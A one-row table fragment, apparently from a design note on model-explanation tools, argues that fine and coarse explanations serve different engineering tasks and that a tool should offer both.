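| Fine explanations help engineers judge single predictions, and coarse ones help them repair the model | The tool should offer both sizes and match them to the task |
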